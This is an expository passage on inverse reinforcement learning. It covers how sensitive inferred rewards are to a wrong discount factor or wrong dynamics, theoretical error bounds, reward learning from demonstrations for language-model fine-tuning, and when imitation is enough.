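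None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount or the dynamics (where actions lead), even by the weaker standard. This is a serious limitation because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then measured how large the resulting error can be, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount or the dynamics can result in a distance of at least 0.5 between the true and the inferred reward.

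This can happen because potential shaping leaves decisions unchanged only at the discount factor used to compute it. Suppose a person's reward is the corridor's true reward plus shaping with γ = 0.8 and a potential of 1,000 in the Hall.

| Person's discount | Going on to the Goal | Waiting forever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −998.2 | −1,000 | Go |
| 0.79 | −998.2 | −952.4 | Wait |

Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.79 but the observer assumes 0.80. The observer will see the person waiting and infer a reward that makes waiting best, even though the person's actual reward makes going on best at 0.80. The example needs rewards hundreds of times larger than the difference between the two choices at 0.80, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of possible rewards might exclude such cases.

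Small errors in the observed behaviour can have equally large effects. For example, two people who choose noisily might have rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 at the Goal. In the maximum-entropy model with λ = 1, their probabilities of entering the Goal from the Hall differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though one wants to reach the Goal and the other wants to avoid it. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this problem.

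### A more hopeful result

Hong and colleagues also start with a negative theorem but reach a more optimistic conclusion. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly like the assumed model but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. The person's action probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one example, the person is a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

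Their positive theorem assumes that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. The error in the inferred parameters then has a limit:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

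The constant c is larger when the behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount can cause, but the bound can be loose. For the corridor, with three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.79 and 0.80, the bound is 1.43. That is the divergence between a person who always takes one action and a model that gives that action a probability of only 24%.

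In their experiments, the reward error shrank as the assumed model of human behaviour improved. One test used recordings of 10 people playing a lunar-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The team cloned a policy from these recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimate of where the person was trying to land steadily improved.

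These results are encouraging for tasks where most of the reward is already known. In the landing game, the only unknown number was the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues set aside the first issue and suggest better measures of distance for future work.

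A known bias can even make a person's behaviour more informative about rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can learn which reward is larger.

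### Demonstrations for language models

The same problem arises on a large scale with language models. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers written by people and is equivalent to behaviour cloning. Many then train a reward model on preference data, in which people compare two answers. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), these comparisons can be noisy and expensive and can put privacy at risk, and researchers have begun to learn reward models from demonstrations instead.

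Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. They apply the maximum-likelihood approach that Zeng and colleagues used for robots, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from a reference model. For language models, it works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and its demonstrated answer.
2. Have the current model write its own answer to the same prompt.
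3. Adjust the reward model to raise the reward of the demonstrated answer and lower that of the model's answer.
4. After a number of such updates, train the language model on the new reward.
5. Repeat with answers from the updated model.

The paper's smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers, which the reference model considers equally likely. Only the third appears in the demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning gives it a probability of 1. If the reward can range from 0 to R, the paper's method gives it a probability of e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)) and each of the others 1 / (2 + e^(R/β)). (The paper prints 2 in the last numerator, but the probabilities would then add up to more than 1.) With R/β = 2, the third answer gets about 79% and the others about 11% each. The unseen answers keep some probability because the reward has an upper limit. As R grows, the result approaches that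 of ordinary fine-tuning.

False negatives can also occur in this example. Suppose the second answer is as good as the third, but no one happened to write it. Whenever the model produces it, step 3 lowers its reward, so it ends up at 11%, the same as a bad answer. As with GAIL, the problem gets worse as the model improves. The two changes in step 3 cancel if the model reproduces a demonstrated answer exactly, but an open question can have many good answers. The update by Li and colleagues doesn't correct for this. A PU loss would do so by treating the model's answers as a mixture of good and bad, as Xu and Denil did with a robot's episodes, though η would have to rise during training.

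They tested whether their method had learned something about people's preferences. They took a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers, trained only on the preferred ones, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two answers in held-out pairs. Fine-tuning gave higher probability to the rejected answers, while both versions of their method gave higher probability to the preferred ones. This is better evidence than a test of imitation, because people had judged both answers. But the held-out pairs came from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show whether the preferences carry over to other situations. They also report a rise from 59.47% to 61.03% on a public leaderboard of language models, but the gain is small and is weak evidence that the model learned human values.

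Later work has questioned how different reward learning is from cloning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as one action and future rewards are not discounted. A fine-tuned model therefore already implies a reward for every token. The paper measures this reward relative to a baseline and uses it for further training. This reward can make training more effective, but it contains no evidence about people's values beyond the demonstrations and the choice of baseline.

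*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) trains a reward to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own outputs. It argues that a model trained on this reward can depart from the demonstrations while still following the intent behind them. That would be an advantage over behavioural cloning, but only if the reward has captured the right intent.

### When imitation is enough

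Skalse and Abate acknowledge that imitation learning doesn't need the expert's true reward. If a robot has to pack boxes in the laboratory where people recorded the demonstrations, its owner can check its work by watching it. Imitation also has some safety advantages. A machine that imitates considerate people will usually act considerately in familiar situations, even if no one can write down what consideration requires. A machine that only imitates also has no reward to pursue in ways that people never would.

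The case for imitation is weaker when a machine has to do better than people or handle situations they have not faced. For example, a machine that perfectly copied a student who started a paper too late would also start too late. A machine meant to help the student needs information about the student's aim, which was to meet the deadline, and the student's behaviour alone does not show this.

Choosing a method by how well it predicts behaviour can mean choosing the one that infers the worse reward. Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls of the grid world had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the version without a near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with one. But an agent that planned with the first version's inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the possible reward, compared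 with 88.5% for the second version's. The first version's planner and reward had been trained together, so they could predict behaviour well as a pair even though the reward was almost useless on its own.

Inspecting the reward directly can catch some of these failures. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the inferred reward as code and improve it through evolutionary search. On simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions, and phone tasks, the method learned accurate rewards that led to strong policies. A person could read such code and notice, for example, that it rewards an agent for waiting in the Hall. But a reader who saw a reward of −1 at the Goal would still need to know something about the expert to tell whether it was a mistake, because that reward would be correct for the anti-rational expert in the corridor.
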